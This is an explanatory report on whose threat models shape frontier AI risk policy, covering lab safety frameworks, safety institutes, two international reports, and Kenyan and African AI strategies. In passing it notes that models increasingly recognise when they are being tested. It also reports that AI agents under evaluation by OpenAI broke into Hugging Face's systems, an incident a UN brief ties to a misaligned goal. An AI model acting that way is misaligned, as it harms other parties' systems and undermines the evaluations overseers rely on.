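# Whose threat models define AI risk for countries without frontier labs

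## What a threat model is and who has written those for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Current examples from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write text and software, and increasingly carry out long tasks without help. Almost all the companies that train such models, known as frontier labs, are in the United States or China, but people use the models nearly everywhere. Since 2023, the labs and a few governments have published accounts of how these models could cause deaths or damage on a very large scale. These accounts largely determine which dangers anyone tests for before a model goes on sale. Other governments have to decide whether to adopt them, adapt them or write their own.

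A threat model is a structured account of how harm could come about: who or what causes it, by which steps, through which weakness, and to whom. The term comes from computer security.

### An attack on a bank

Suppose five criminals want to rob a mid-sized bank. They write convincing e-mails, but none of them could find a flaw in banking software. These five are the actor in the threat model. The capability comes from an AI model they subscribe to, which can read code, find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. The weakness is a payments server that the bank last updated eight months ago. Over a weekend, the group gets in and sends transfers abroad. The victims are the bank and its customers. The loss is twenty million dollars, plus several days in which customers can't make or receive payments through their accounts.

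Laying out the attack this way shows several points where it can fail. Updating the server would stop it, as would a model that refused to help or a rule that held large transfers for a day. Measuring the model alone gives no information about the server or the rule. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes risk modelling as a bridge between the source of a risk, such as a dangerous capability, and the harm. Its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), adds that capability analyses often miss how attackers behave, which targets they choose and the precise path they take.

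The AI's share of the work can vary too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), drawing on Google's work, uses "uplift" for cases where a model helps people do what they could not do alone, as with the five criminals. It uses "autonomy" for cases where the model itself runs the attack, from first reconnaissance to final objective.

Security engineers usually begin a threat model from the asset, the attacker or the system. Starting from the asset, they list what a bank must protect (balances, records, the ability to make payments) and look for what could damage it. Starting from the attacker, they describe who would want to rob the bank and what money, skill and patience those people have. Starting from the system, they draw the bank's software and the data moving through it, and examine each point where data passes from one party's control to another's. The choice affects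 what they find. A team that thinks only about criminals may overlook that every payment depends on one telephone company, which a drawing of the system would probably show.

Frontier labs tend to start from the attacker and describe the defender in much less detail. One threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), concerned help with weapons for people with "basic technical backgrounds", and a higher one concerned help for moderately resourced state programmes. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, a model in the second of three cyber tiers can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A third-tier model can do more, against even harder systems. A model's tier therefore depends partly on an assumption about how well its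 victims are defended. A first-tier model, which may help with known methods of attack, might be enough to empty a bank that relies on an old, poorly defended server. This is an inference from the wording of the tiers, and no experiment supports it.

### From threat model to test to release

An evaluation is a repeatable test of what a model can do, or tends to do, that bears on a risk. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how Google derives evaluations from a threat model. Google first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. It then defines the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm through those paths, which it calls a critical capability level. Before a new frontier model is first released to outside users, Google runs "early warning evaluations" that test the scenarios in the threat model.

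If the results show that a model has reached a critical level for misuse, Google requires safeguards that reduce the remaining risk of an outside release to an acceptable level. It also requires adequate security for the model's weights, the trained numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. If a model reaches none of the listed levels, Google deems the risk acceptable, reasoning that such a model should lack the capabilities that the severe scenarios require. OpenAI similarly does not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is too high.

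In the bank example, evaluators would build a copy of a payments server, give the model the tools a criminal would have, and count how often it breaks in. A high count might lead the lab to delay the release, add monitoring, or limit access to customers it has vetted. The count's relevance to a particular bank depends on how closely the copy resembles that bank's server.

In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had met the "Critical" cyber threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security holes and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of strongly defended systems without human direction. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation, which brought stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had put the extra computation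 needed for the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Labs also adjust thresholds when their view of a threat changes. In May, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons so that it would "better track the threat model of concern".

All of this depends on the first step. If nobody has foreseen a path to harm, there is no capability level or test for it, and a lab can find a model acceptable without having looked. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, argue that tests whose assumptions come from a narrow set of contexts may miss risks specific to other environments. Google partly addresses this by continuing to look for new risk domains, monitoring its models after release and dealing with other harms under separate company practices. But monitoring after release can only detect a path once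 somebody has started to use it, and it works best where the company already knows what to look for.

### Where the frontier threat models came from

In 2023 METR, a research non-profit in California, introduced the idea that a company should tie its safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of its models, and Anthropic put the first such policy into effect that September. In November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It invited 30 nations, including Brazil and Chile, according to a notice on the expert panel for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The declaration that governments signed there expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned loss of control and disinformation. Some governments without frontier labs were therefore present from the start, but companies and new government institutes,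 first in Britain and the United States, did most of the work of turning those concerns into thresholds and tests.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. Nine belong to US companies or their subsidiaries, and the other three to Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. None comes from a poorer country. Companies based outside the United States don't always list different dangers from the US companies. G42 monitors for biological threats and offensive hacking, and Naver covers loss of control and misuse such as biochemical weapons. Cohere is the exception, as its framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. Nvidia, a US company, also lists discrimination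 alongside the more usual risks.

Four risks recur across these documents, though unevenly.

- Biological and chemical weapons appear in eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison. The typical concern is a model that enables a novice to make a known weapon or an expert to make a new one.
- Cyberattack also appears in eleven, if Cohere's entry on malware counts. The bank is a small example; the frameworks have critical infrastructure in mind.
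- Automated AI research appears in six. Google includes it because models that speed up AI development could, without proper management, reduce society's ability to handle every other AI risk. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress in AI capabilities, measured against 2018 to 2024.
- Loss of control appears in about five, under names that include misalignment and autonomous replication. OpenAI, which added it in its 2026 governance framework, means by it that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

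Google and OpenAI now also list harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. Local language and politics probably matter most in this category. OpenAI calls its approach to it exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI wrote the governance framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It lists the US government, the European Commission and unspecified "other government agencies" among the sources of advice on its risk assessment. Governments that can regulate the labs can influence these documents in a way that others cannot. The documents also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. In August 2026, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, an older document that partly overlaps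 with the governance framework and under which OpenAI classified Astra. If a country copies a lab's list of risks into law, that list may soon be out of date.

### The institutes and their network

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. Most have changed their names, including Britain's, which became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Ireri and colleagues summarise AISI's research agenda as covering cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, so it overlaps heavily with the companies' lists.

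The US body began as the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, the commerce secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches a September 2026 executive order that instructed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

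According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre will evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It will also examine foreign models for back doors and hostile influence, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Its tests may be excellent, but a foreign regulator that relies on them depends on a body instructed to resist some foreign regulation.

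Testing for the US government is still voluntary for the labs. Newsday (2026) reported an order that sets up a framework for federal agencies to vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. In September, six US companies also signed a voluntary accord, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Under the accord, companies apparently choose their own evaluators and don't have to publish the findings, as TechSpot noted.

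The institutes work together through a group founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only one that is not wealthy. Latin America and South Asia have no members, and China is not a member either. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK government announced that Britain would coordinate it.

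The new name fits the work. In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guidance, for independent evaluators. AISI says it covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping proper logs. This can help a Kenyan evaluator as much as a British one with how to measure, but both still need a threat model to know what is worth measuring. A companion piece by France's institute, on limited resources, comes close to that problem. It advises settling first which decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. For a frontier lab, the decision is usually about release. A government without a lab seldom controls that, and is more likely to be deciding whether a hospital or a tax office should use a model already on the market.

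### Model risk, deployment risk and four positions

This difference in decisions corresponds to two kinds of risk. Model risk comes from what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack. Deployment risk comes from how people use a model in a particular place. If the bank's own AI assistant misunderstands a customer who writes in a regional language and pays the wrong person, the loss involves no criminal and no unusual capability. The two risks can combine, as when a bank gives an assistant access to its payments system and an attacker learns to steer it. The companies' frameworks deal mostly with model risk.

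Governments and researchers outside the main AI powers disagree about how much of this work they can use. Four positions recur, and a single government may combine them. The first is that frontier risks are the same everywhere, because a pathogen or a hacking tool works in any country, so a sound test need not be repeated in each. The second is that the severe harms are the same but arrive by different local routes, such as through a payments network with no backup, which tests designed elsewhere may not cover. The third is that the ordinary harms of deployment, such as a medical tool that fails in a local language, matter more than rare catastrophes and deserve the scarce money and staff. The fourth is that dependence on foreign models is itself the main risk, because a company or government abroad can withdraw a system that a country's banks and ministries rely on.

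## Two international reports on AI risk and who wrote them

A government that can't test frontier models itself has to rely on others' findings, and two reports from 2026 provide them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in February, and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its *Preliminary Report* in July. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the first project and co-chairs the UN panel, but the reports differ a good deal in which dangers they cover and at what length.

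### The International AI Safety Report

The mandate comes from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where governments asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI. Britain still has a large part in the work. Staff from AISI run the secretariat with staff from Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and the Crown owns the copyright.

The report's advisory panel has nominees from the governments of at least 29 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, India and Indonesia are on the published list, but the United States is not. The advisers comment on drafts, and the writers, who work under the chair, decide what to do with the comments.

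The writing team has 34 members, including Bengio. About two thirds work at American or British institutions, and most of the others work in Canada or continental Europe. One works at Concordia AI in Beijing. Nobody on the team lists an employer in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, though an employer's location is weak evidence of where a person comes from. The outside reviewers were more varied. They included the African Centre for Technology Studies and Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan language-technology company, but also OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose products the report assesses.

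The International AI Safety Report synthesises existing research and makes no policy recommendations. Its second edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The first edition, published in January 2025, also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The second edition omits these subjects, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work.

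### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. Its mandate is to produce an annual summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, without prescribing policy or covering military uses. The members first met in March 2026 and produced the preliminary report in about three months. In that time they met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online.

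The members come from 37 countries. Eight are from Africa and four from Latin America and the Caribbean, while the United States, China and Germany have two each. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The membership list gives members' countries but not their employers, so it doesn't show how many work at universities or companies in countries with frontier labs. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the report represents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund supported the work.

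The panel accepted journal articles, preprints, reports by UN agencies, company documents and news stories as evidence, and their quality varies. For example, the panel writes that an AI health assistant in a national health application sorted patients with 93% accuracy, against 85% for a "comparable foreign solution". The source for these figures is a trade-press article about a product of Sber, a Russian company.

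The two reports divide their space as follows. The UN figures are estimates, because the same subjects come up in several of its chapters.

| Risk | Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 8 pages | About 1 page |
| Cyberattack | 7 pages | About 2 pages |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 7 pages | A few sentences |
| Manipulation, fraud and false content | 12 pages | About 5 pages |
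| Reliability | 5 pages | About 2 pages |
| Work and the economy | 5 pages | About 2 pages |
| Human autonomy | 7 pages | About 2 pages, mostly on chatbot companions and mental health |
| Neglected languages and cultures | No chapter | About 2 pages |
| Children's rights and safety | No chapter | About 2 pages |
| Environment | Outside its scope | A few sentences |

The main text of the UN report is only about a quarter as long, so cyberattacks get a similar share of both reports, but biological weapons do not. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The UN panel lists biological and chemical misuse by non-state actors among the subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions. Its mandate also excludes military subjects, and so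 part of this topic. A health ministry that read only the UN report could easily miss that nearly every frontier company's safety framework covers this danger.

### What they find about poorer countries

The Safety Report's most direct statement on the subject is in a foreword by India's electronics and information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. Vaishnaw writes that for India and the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness", and calls for responsible openness of models and fair access to computing power and data. None of the eight risk chapters is about access or inclusion. The Safety Report does note that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

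The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI goes much further. It finds the Global South "disproportionately exposed" to the risks of AI because of reliance on foreign software, limited local capacity to withstand harm, and gaps in data that make systems perform worse there. The reasoning is plausible, but the citations are weak: an essay on "artificial intelligence colonialism", a study of AI's water use, and an outlook for critical minerals. For a similar claim about vulnerability to misuse, the panel cites a dataset of stereotypes. None of these sources compares how often AI causes harm in rich and poor countries, so a government can't use them to estimate how much larger its own risk is.

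The evidence on language is firmer. Between seven and nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. The panel cites a 2025 study of medical translation by Nigatu and colleagues, which found that machine translation into or out of such languages can produce serious errors. In Tigrinya, it turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes, and it changed antibiotics to insecticides in a sentence telling a patient what they had received intravenously. These examples don't establish how common such errors are, but they show that a system's good results in English are no reason to trust it in a Tigrinya-speaking clinic. The panel concludes that AI isn't ready for high-stakes use without testing in the local language and culture.

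The panel also mentions more deliberate harm. It notes that safeguards against misuse may not fit local habits, and that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might go through mobile-money platforms in local languages. Elsewhere it warns that most countries depend on systems they can't build, inspect or audit, and that a supplier could coerce them by withdrawing computing power. The document therefore includes worries about frontier capabilities, local routes to harm, everyday failures and foreign dependence. The panel doesn't rank them, so a government with a small budget has to do that itself.

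### The safety session in Geneva

The panel presented its report at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of the safety session on the second day, shows that the organisers had framed the session around "interoperability", meaning making national rules compatible without making them identical.

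Speakers gave practical reasons for wanting this. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates said that no two regulators currently mean the same thing by "high-risk AI". A representative of Infosys, an Indian technology company, described trying to match transparency rules. One international standard requires a model whose results people can explain, while EU law requires system logs and other evidence. The company had hoped an AI model could match them automatically, but found that it had to compare the individual requirements.

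This work relies on existing frameworks, and several delegates objected to who had written them. Pakistan's delegate said that a small number of states and firms set the standards for trustworthy AI, often through national safety institutes in which most of the world has no voice. The delegate argued that safety depends on language, culture and local conditions, so these standards would be "exported rather than shared". Pakistan wanted the UN to develop safety norms with all countries as equals, and it wanted help with testing because "a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess".

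South Africa took a softer line. Its delegate credited the OECD's principles, the EU's AI Act and a code of conduct begun by the G7 group of wealthy countries with creating a shared baseline. The delegate also warned that pursuing digital sovereignty could produce isolated sets of rules, and that poorly designed governance could reinforce existing inequalities. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) reports that South Africa also demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. Orembo criticises the session for assuming that countries already agree on what safety is.

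Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, co-chaired the session and drew on the panel's figures. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. About three quarters of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States. "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence," the minister said. Those with the most computing power have more influence over which risks get measured, which languages tests cover and whose certificates count.

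The minister proposed a modest remedy in which countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk classifications, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and methods for testing in several languages before the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes these as technical measures that countries can put in place even as geopolitical tension rises. That is probably right for incident reports, but risk classifications are harder because someone has to decide whether a mistranslated prescription belongs in the same class as a model that can break into a bank.

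Some people had difficulty taking part. A researcher from an Indian centre for responsible AI couldn't get a visa in time, so a colleague read out the centre's statement.

### Whether wider authorship changes the findings

Pakistan's argument implies that a broader group of authors would reach different conclusions. The two reports allow only a rough test of this, because they differ in mandate as well as authorship. The Safety Report's history suggests that the mandate matters a great deal. Its first edition covered bias, privacy and environmental impacts, and the second left them out after a decision to narrow the scope. Much of the difference in the table could come from that decision.

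Where the reports cover the same ground, they mostly agree. Both find that capabilities are advancing faster than methods for managing the risks, that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because they may act too late if they wait for firm evidence. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, since the UN panel cites the Safety Report for the evidence dilemma and several other points. Besides Bengio, two members of the panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. A lead writer of the Safety Report told the Geneva session that the two reports were "very complementary", with the UN's more holistic and the other more detailed on frontier risks.

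The panel's next publication suggests that a group drawn from more countries can still focus on frontier risks. In July the panel had named the environment, child safety and governance among possible subjects for short briefs. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel devoted its first brief to the incident and announced it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. It warned that a local failure could spread across borders, but it did not predict a severe loss of control. The panel's forty experts, who come from every region, gave their first detailed study to a danger that the labs also list, although the timing owed much to the incident.

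Wider membership may still have affected what the panel noticed. Its attention to Tigrinya, mobile money and foreign dependence could reflect its eight African members, but it could also reflect its mandate to cover every kind of impact. Even with wider membership, the panel borrowed language for its definition of AI, which Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces to earlier wording from the OECD and the EU. Salvaggio argues that the panel's changes to that wording make the people who build these systems even less visible.

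Broad membership can also give a panel's assessments political legitimacy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who has represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues that scientific assessments need this legitimacy as well as credibility. Pakistan, for example, may accept a warning about loss of control more readily from a body whose members include a Pakistani, even if the content of the warning is the same.

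The available research limits both groups of authors. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges that evidence on AI's impacts comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings. Economic studies concentrate on advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs, and the panel cautions that policy based on them may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. For its account of AI's hacking abilities, the panel relies largely on publications by Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The panel assesses existing research, so it can't report a failure that nobody has looked for. It could warn about the Tigrinya translations because Nigatu and colleagues had tested them.

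## Kenya and other African governments: the risks their AI strategies name

Kenya is the only African member of the International Network, but its government started from different worries than the frontier labs when it set out the risks of AI. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) is mainly a plan for economic growth. The International Science Council (2026) summarises its primary aim as turning Kenya from a consumer of AI into a regional leader and net exporter. The drafters held interviews, focus groups and town hall meetings, and ran an online survey that people in 17 of the country's 47 counties answered. Germany, the European Union, Canada and Britain supported the work. According to *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030* by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, Kenya is the sixteenth African country with a national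 AI strategy.

### The risks in Kenya's strategy

Jobs come first in the strategy's list of public concerns. Many Kenyans fear that automation will eliminate jobs in farming, manufacturing and services, when young people already struggle to find work. The drafters also heard that many Kenyans who work in AI can't get beyond entry-level jobs such as labelling training data.

Another concern is "data colonialism", a phrase that compares foreign companies' collection of data to the extraction of raw materials under colonial rule. The strategy applies it to Kenya's heavy reliance on data centres abroad to store and process information about its people. The government fears that this could expose the country to outside manipulation, breaches of privacy and threats to national security. People interviewed for the strategy also complained that big technology companies have "disproportionate influence"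 and take opportunities from smaller Kenyan firms. Researchers have since called this worry "platform power".

Some of Kenya's concerns overlap with those of the labs. The strategy mentions automated phishing, sophisticated hacking and deepfakes, and proposes a task force on AI-specific threats within a planned national cybersecurity centre. But neither its list of public concerns nor its table of challenges includes biological weapons or a loss of control over AI systems.

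The table of challenges includes dependence on foreign hardware. Export controls, high prices or shortages could keep Kenya from getting advanced chips, so the government wants a national factory making AI chips within five years. That seems very unlikely, because a chip factory needs a great deal of electricity and water, and the strategy itself describes the country's supplies of both as inconsistent. Even buying chips is expensive. According to Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?*, a single Nvidia A100, a processor widely used for AI, cost the equivalent of 75% of Kenya's GDP per person.

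The government's attitude to foreign technology companies is inconsistent, perhaps because it needs their money. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have committed $1 billion to data centres and local-language models in Kenya. The strategy lists this investment among the country's strengths. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an example of how African countries could become dependent.

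### A sandbox but no testing institute

Several people interviewed for the strategy said Kenya needed platforms for testing AI, and that someone should define AI safety for the Global South. The strategy lists "AI risk and safety frameworks" among its themes. When the government published it, Kenya had no law specifically about AI and relied on older laws, such as its Data Protection Act of 2019.

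Kenya's Communications Authority has since set up a regulatory sandbox for new AI applications. Sandboxes let companies test products under a regulator's supervision, usually on a limited scale. Orembo, who sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, considers it an encouraging first step but says Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems. A sandbox probably suits a Nairobi start-up with a new lending app better than it suits OpenAI, whose models Kenyans can already use over the internet.

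Kenya's membership in the International Network doesn't fill this gap. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, represented the country at the network's launch. The other members had set up safety institutes by August 2025, according to Segun and colleagues, but no African country had one. Kenya has contributed tasks to the network's joint tests, yet it appears to have no public body that can independently test a frontier model.

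By one measure Kenya is still ahead of the rest of the continent. The Global Index on Responsible AI, whose researchers collected data between 2021 and 2023, looked for evidence of work on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI in 41 African countries and found some in 11. Only Kenya had evidence in all three of the index's categories, which cover government frameworks, government actions and the work of other organisations. This is a low bar, since the Kenyan government document that Segun and colleagues describe is a digital master plan that called for a future AI strategy to ensure safety.

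### What other governments say

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) compares how African governments talk about AI. It covers 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. It also covers the national strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries, along with the African Union's continental strategy.

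The collection was too small and varied for statistical text analysis, so the researchers read every document in full. They used their judgement to rate each strategy's tone, emphasis on development, prominence of safety and risk, and how specific it was about institutions and enforcement. They sorted the speakers into three groups. "Development Champions" talk mostly about growth, "Governance Advocates" give more weight to ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers" combine the two.

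All fourteen strategies, including the African Union's, received a "high" rating for emphasis on development. So did every set of speeches except Morocco's, which received "medium". Safety ratings varied much more. The six strategies rated "low" were those of Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia. The table gives the safety ratings for the governments whose strategies and speeches both appear in the study.

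| Government | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

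In this study, "safety" covers ethics, governance and risk management in general, so a government can get a high rating without having considered frontier risks. Where governments discuss risk, they mostly mean disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan call these "proximate" risks. They found little sustained attention anywhere to "structural" risks, such as the concentration of power in a few companies or states, weaker democratic control, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare.

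For Kenya, that conclusion partly results from how the risks were sorted. Iluobe and Selvan count data colonialism and platform power as proximate risks, although their definition of structural risk includes concentrated power and they later add technological dependence. Kenya's strategy refers several times to foreign data centres, chips and funding. It would be fairer to say that the Kenyan government worries a good deal about dependence and very little about what frontier models might do.

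Coding documents in this way can show what governments choose to say about AI, but not what they spend or whom they hire. A minister addressing investors will naturally talk about growth, and a strategy can promise an office that nobody funds. Ethiopia's strategy rates fairly well on safety, but the country's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that "our slumber worries me more than AI". Silence is also hard to interpret, because officials who never mention loss of control may not have thought about it or may expect richer countries to deal with it.

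Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge several of these limits and add that they left out some material because of language and translation. They don't report a second coder, so it is unclear whether another reader would have given the same ratings. Small differences, such as those between Ghana and Nigeria, therefore deserve little weight. But every government stresses development and hardly any discusses frontier risks, and that contrast is large enough that a second coder would probably find it too.

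The African Union's 2024 strategy leaves some room for frontier risks. As Segun and colleagues summarise it, the eleventh of its fifteen areas for action covers technical standards for safety and security. It calls for governments to develop flexible rules for "advanced and complex AI Systems", and for an annual safety conference and an expert group on peace and security. The African Union has since appointed the experts. The rest depends on member states, which have to turn the strategy into their own laws and budgets.

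### Why passing a frontier test may not be enough

One reason for a government to neglect frontier risks is that it faces more pressing ones. Orembo bases this argument on the conditions around a model once people start using it.

Suppose a lender in Nairobi uses a frontier model to decide on loans, and it turns down a market trader who earns a good living but is paid in cash and has no payslips. The model may have passed every test for hacking and biological weapons, but those results have no bearing on the loan. In a country with a strong data protection authority, the trader could demand an explanation, and a court could order the lender to change its practice. But if the regulator has few staff and a court case takes years, the lender has little reason to do anything.

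Orembo argues that people who discuss AI safety often assume a country has working courts, regulators with real powers, reliable electricity and internet connections, formal jobs that leave records, and a press that can expose failures. A company's transparency report is useful when courts, regulators or the press can act on it, and may have no effect where they can't. A diagnostic tool that worked well in the laboratory still fails patients if it shuts down during a power cut, and Brookings reports that only 51.5% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had access to electricity in 2022.

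Orembo describes kinds of harm but doesn't count cases, so the argument can't show how common these harms are or how they compare with a major cyberattack. It does show that a frontier test can't replace a check in the place where people will use the system. The labs might well agree and reply that the lender or the hospital should do that second check, but this doesn't help much in a country where nobody can carry it out. Orembo accepts that the frontier concerns are legitimate, and suggests that African countries pool their few experts in a regional institute under the African Union.

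### An African agenda on a borrowed outline

Segun and 24 co-authors tried to define more fully what AI safety should cover in Africa. They adopted the first *International AI Safety Report*'s division of risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic effects, and added African examples.

Malicious use covers election interference, government surveillance and fraud. In Uganda, police said facial recognition cameras had helped them track down more than 836 suspects, and activists feared the government would use the cameras against its opponents. In Ghana, criminals have used deepfakes to impersonate people's relatives in mobile-money scams. Malfunction covers systems that work badly because their developers trained them mostly on Western data. The systemic effects include the loss of outsourced office work, which employs large numbers of Kenyans, and electronic waste, some of which ends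 up at a dump in Accra.

Frontier risks get less space in the agenda or take on a different meaning. The agenda has no entry for biological weapons. The labs use "loss of control" for models that escape human control, but the agenda's section under that heading covers autonomous drones, private military contractors and the danger that extremist groups could hijack military technology.

The evidence is uneven. OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write comments and articles about Ghana's presidential election. Segun and colleagues claim that altered audio clips and bots worsened ethnic tensions around Kenya's 2022 election, citing a BBC article whose title refers to misinformation about academic qualifications. Iluobe and Selvan repeat the claim a year later, citing Segun and colleagues. The claim may be true, but the second paper adds no independent evidence for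 it.

Segun and colleagues propose five measures: AI regulation guided by human rights, an African safety institute, public education about AI, an early warning system, and a yearly African Union forum with a mandate of at least ten years. The forum would publish an annual report on incidents and emerging risks and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states. Joint negotiation is probably the most useful of the forum's tasks, because a single African country has little to offer OpenAI or Google in return for better safeguards.

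The early warning system would scan social media, messaging services and radio for deepfakes and organised disinformation. It would flag inflammatory stories in languages such as Kiswahili and Oromo, and developers would test its accuracy in more than 25 African languages. It could save lives during an ethnic conflict, but it could also help a government find its critics, a danger the same authors describe in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Who runs the system matters more than the software, but they don't say who would. They expect journalists, community peacebuilders and the authorities to act on its warnings.

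### Whether weak institutions make capable AI more dangerous

Eight months before that agenda appeared, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that poorer countries have their own reasons to worry about frontier AI. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they expected such systems within five to ten years. They describe six dangers.

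- Companies in rich countries could automate work that they now send abroad, and poorer countries would lose the advantage of cheap labour.
- Armed groups could obtain autonomous weapons from foreign backers or smugglers, as some already do with drones. Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017.
- Governments could watch and silence critics at very low cost, with AI systems that never refuse an order.
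- AI could manipulate people more easily where trust in technology is high and schooling is limited.
- Western values built into the models could displace local cultures.
- An AI system with goals that conflict with human welfare could cause mass death.

The last danger is much the same for every country, but the other five depend on local conditions, such as weak courts and regulators. Orembo cites these weaknesses to explain why testing a model's capabilities isn't enough. Abungu and colleagues use the same weaknesses to explain why greater capabilities would do more damage in such countries, where little would stop a government or an armed group from misusing them.

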